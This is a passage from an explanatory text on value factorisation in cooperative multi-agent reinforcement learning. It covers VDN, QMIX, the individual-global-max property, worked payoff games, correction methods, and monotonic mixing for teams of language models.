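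Difference utilities require the designer to calculate what G would have been if an agent had acted differently. Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017), in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, consider this impractical in many settings, and let the agents learn a division from the team's reward alone. Each agent has a neural network that scores each of its possible actions, based only on what that agent has observed. During training, the program adds up the scores of the actions the agents took and adjusts all the networks so that the total better predicts the team's return. After training, each agent takes the action its network scores highest.

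In tests with two agents in a maze, this worked much better than training the agents separately or training one controller for both. The single controller sometimes produced a "lazy agent". Once one agent had learned something useful, the second agent's experiments mostly got in the first one's way and lowered the team's reward, so the controller learned to keep the second agent idle.

The agents can act separately because a sum is highest when each of its terms is highest. The actions that are best by each agent's own scores are therefore also jointly best, a property researchers call individual-global-max. With 168 agents each choosing one of seven nights, this means comparing 1,176 individual scores instead of about 10¹⁴² joint choices.

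A sum is a very restrictive way to get this property. *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues, 2020) gives a game in which two agents each choose A or B. The team gets 0 if both choose A, 1 if they choose differently and 8 if both choose B. If the team's value were a sum of scores, one for each agent's choice, the two outcomes where the agents match would have the same total value as the two where they differ, but the totals are 8 and 2.

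Rashid and colleagues therefore replace the sum with any function that never falls when an agent's score rises. In their game, each agent can score A as 0 and B as 1, and the function can turn totals of 0, 1 and 2 into 0, 1 and 8. The actions each agent scores highest are still best for the team, because switching agents to those actions one at a time never lowers the team's value. Their program, QMIX, learns this function with a second neural network whose weights can't be negative. QMIX learned faster and performed better than summing the scores in battles from the computer game StarCraft II, where a separate agent controls each unit.

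Monotonic mixing still can't represent the piano game. If a robot scores lifting above leaving the piano alone, then lifting must be at least as good whatever the other robot does, but lifting alone is a disaster. A sum can't represent the game either, and Garrido-Merchán calculates that even the closest sum is wrong by 8 for every combination of actions, however much data is used. It may still lead to the right actions. If the robots try all combinations equally often, the closest sum gives 0 when both lift, −4 when one does and −8 when neither does, so both will lift.

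With a third action, the sum also gets the decision wrong. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use this game:

| | Second agent: A | Second agent: B | Second agent: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent: A | 8 | −12 | −12 |
| First agent: B | −12 | 3 | 0 |
| First agent: C | −12 | 0 | 5 |

If the agents try all combinations equally often, A yields an average of −5.3, B −3 and C −2.3. The closest sum ranks each agent's actions by these averages, so both agents choose C and get 5 instead of 8. A is the best choice only if the other agent also chooses A, which it usually doesn't do while the agents are exploring.

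The problem also arises when agents can replace each other. *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026) studies it in maintenance, where one working part may be enough. Suppose repairing neither of two parts is worth 0, repairing one is worth 4, and repairing both is worth 3. If each agent assumes the other is equally likely to repair or do nothing, repairing is worth 3.5 on average and doing nothing is worth 2. A sum of individual utilities therefore leads both agents to repair, which is worth 3 rather than the 4 they would get if only one did.

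### Representing the best action and finding it

Baisero, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing Incomplete Value Function Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give a simple formula for every team value with the individual-global-max property:

Q = w·f(a₁, …, aₙ) + b.

Here aᵢ is the score of agent i's action minus the highest score among that agent's actions, so it is zero or negative. The function f is zero if every agent takes its best action and negative otherwise. The value of the best joint action is b, and w is any positive number, which may differ for each joint action. For the piano game, let b be 8, let f be the sum of the aᵢ, and let leaving the piano score 1 less than lifting it. If w is 20 when one robot lifts and 4 when neither does, the formula gives −12 and 0, which match the game's values.

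Adding such a correction improved both the sum and QMIX in tests on StarCraft II and a cooperative cooking game. Baisero and colleagues also stress that an agent's scores only rank its actions and don't estimate future reward. A high score therefore doesn't mean the agent contributed a lot, let alone that it is well off.

Even a method that can represent the right values may not learn them. Tao and colleagues show that QPLEX, an earlier method designed to represent every team value with this property, can settle permanently on a worse joint action, depending on where it starts. They propose training in rounds. After the agents settle on a joint action worth 5 in the table above, the program subtracts 5 from every entry and replaces negative results with 0. This leaves 3 where both choose A and 0 everywhere else, so A becomes the best choice on average and the agents find it in the next round.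 If a round brings no improvement, the program keeps the choice from the previous round.

Tao and colleagues tested this on eight predators that had to hunt in groups of at least two and lost points for attacking alone. Every method did well without this penalty. With a penalty of 5, the existing methods learned not to attack and scored about 0, while the new method still caught prey. But the new method relies on a separate network that estimates the value of joint actions, and the agents first have to come across good joint actions. In random games with five agents and eight actions each, rewards were so rare that the new method often failed too, though it did better than the alternatives.

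Researchers now also use monotonic mixing for teams of language models, for example in *Agent Q-Mix* (2026) and *Learning Who Talks to Whom* (2026). After training, each model can choose its own action, and the combined actions maximize the learned team value. That value may be wrong if the best action for one model depends on what another is doing at the same time. For example, if one of two models should write a program while the other checks it, the better role for each depends on which role the other takes, so no monotonic mixture of their scores can represent the task.
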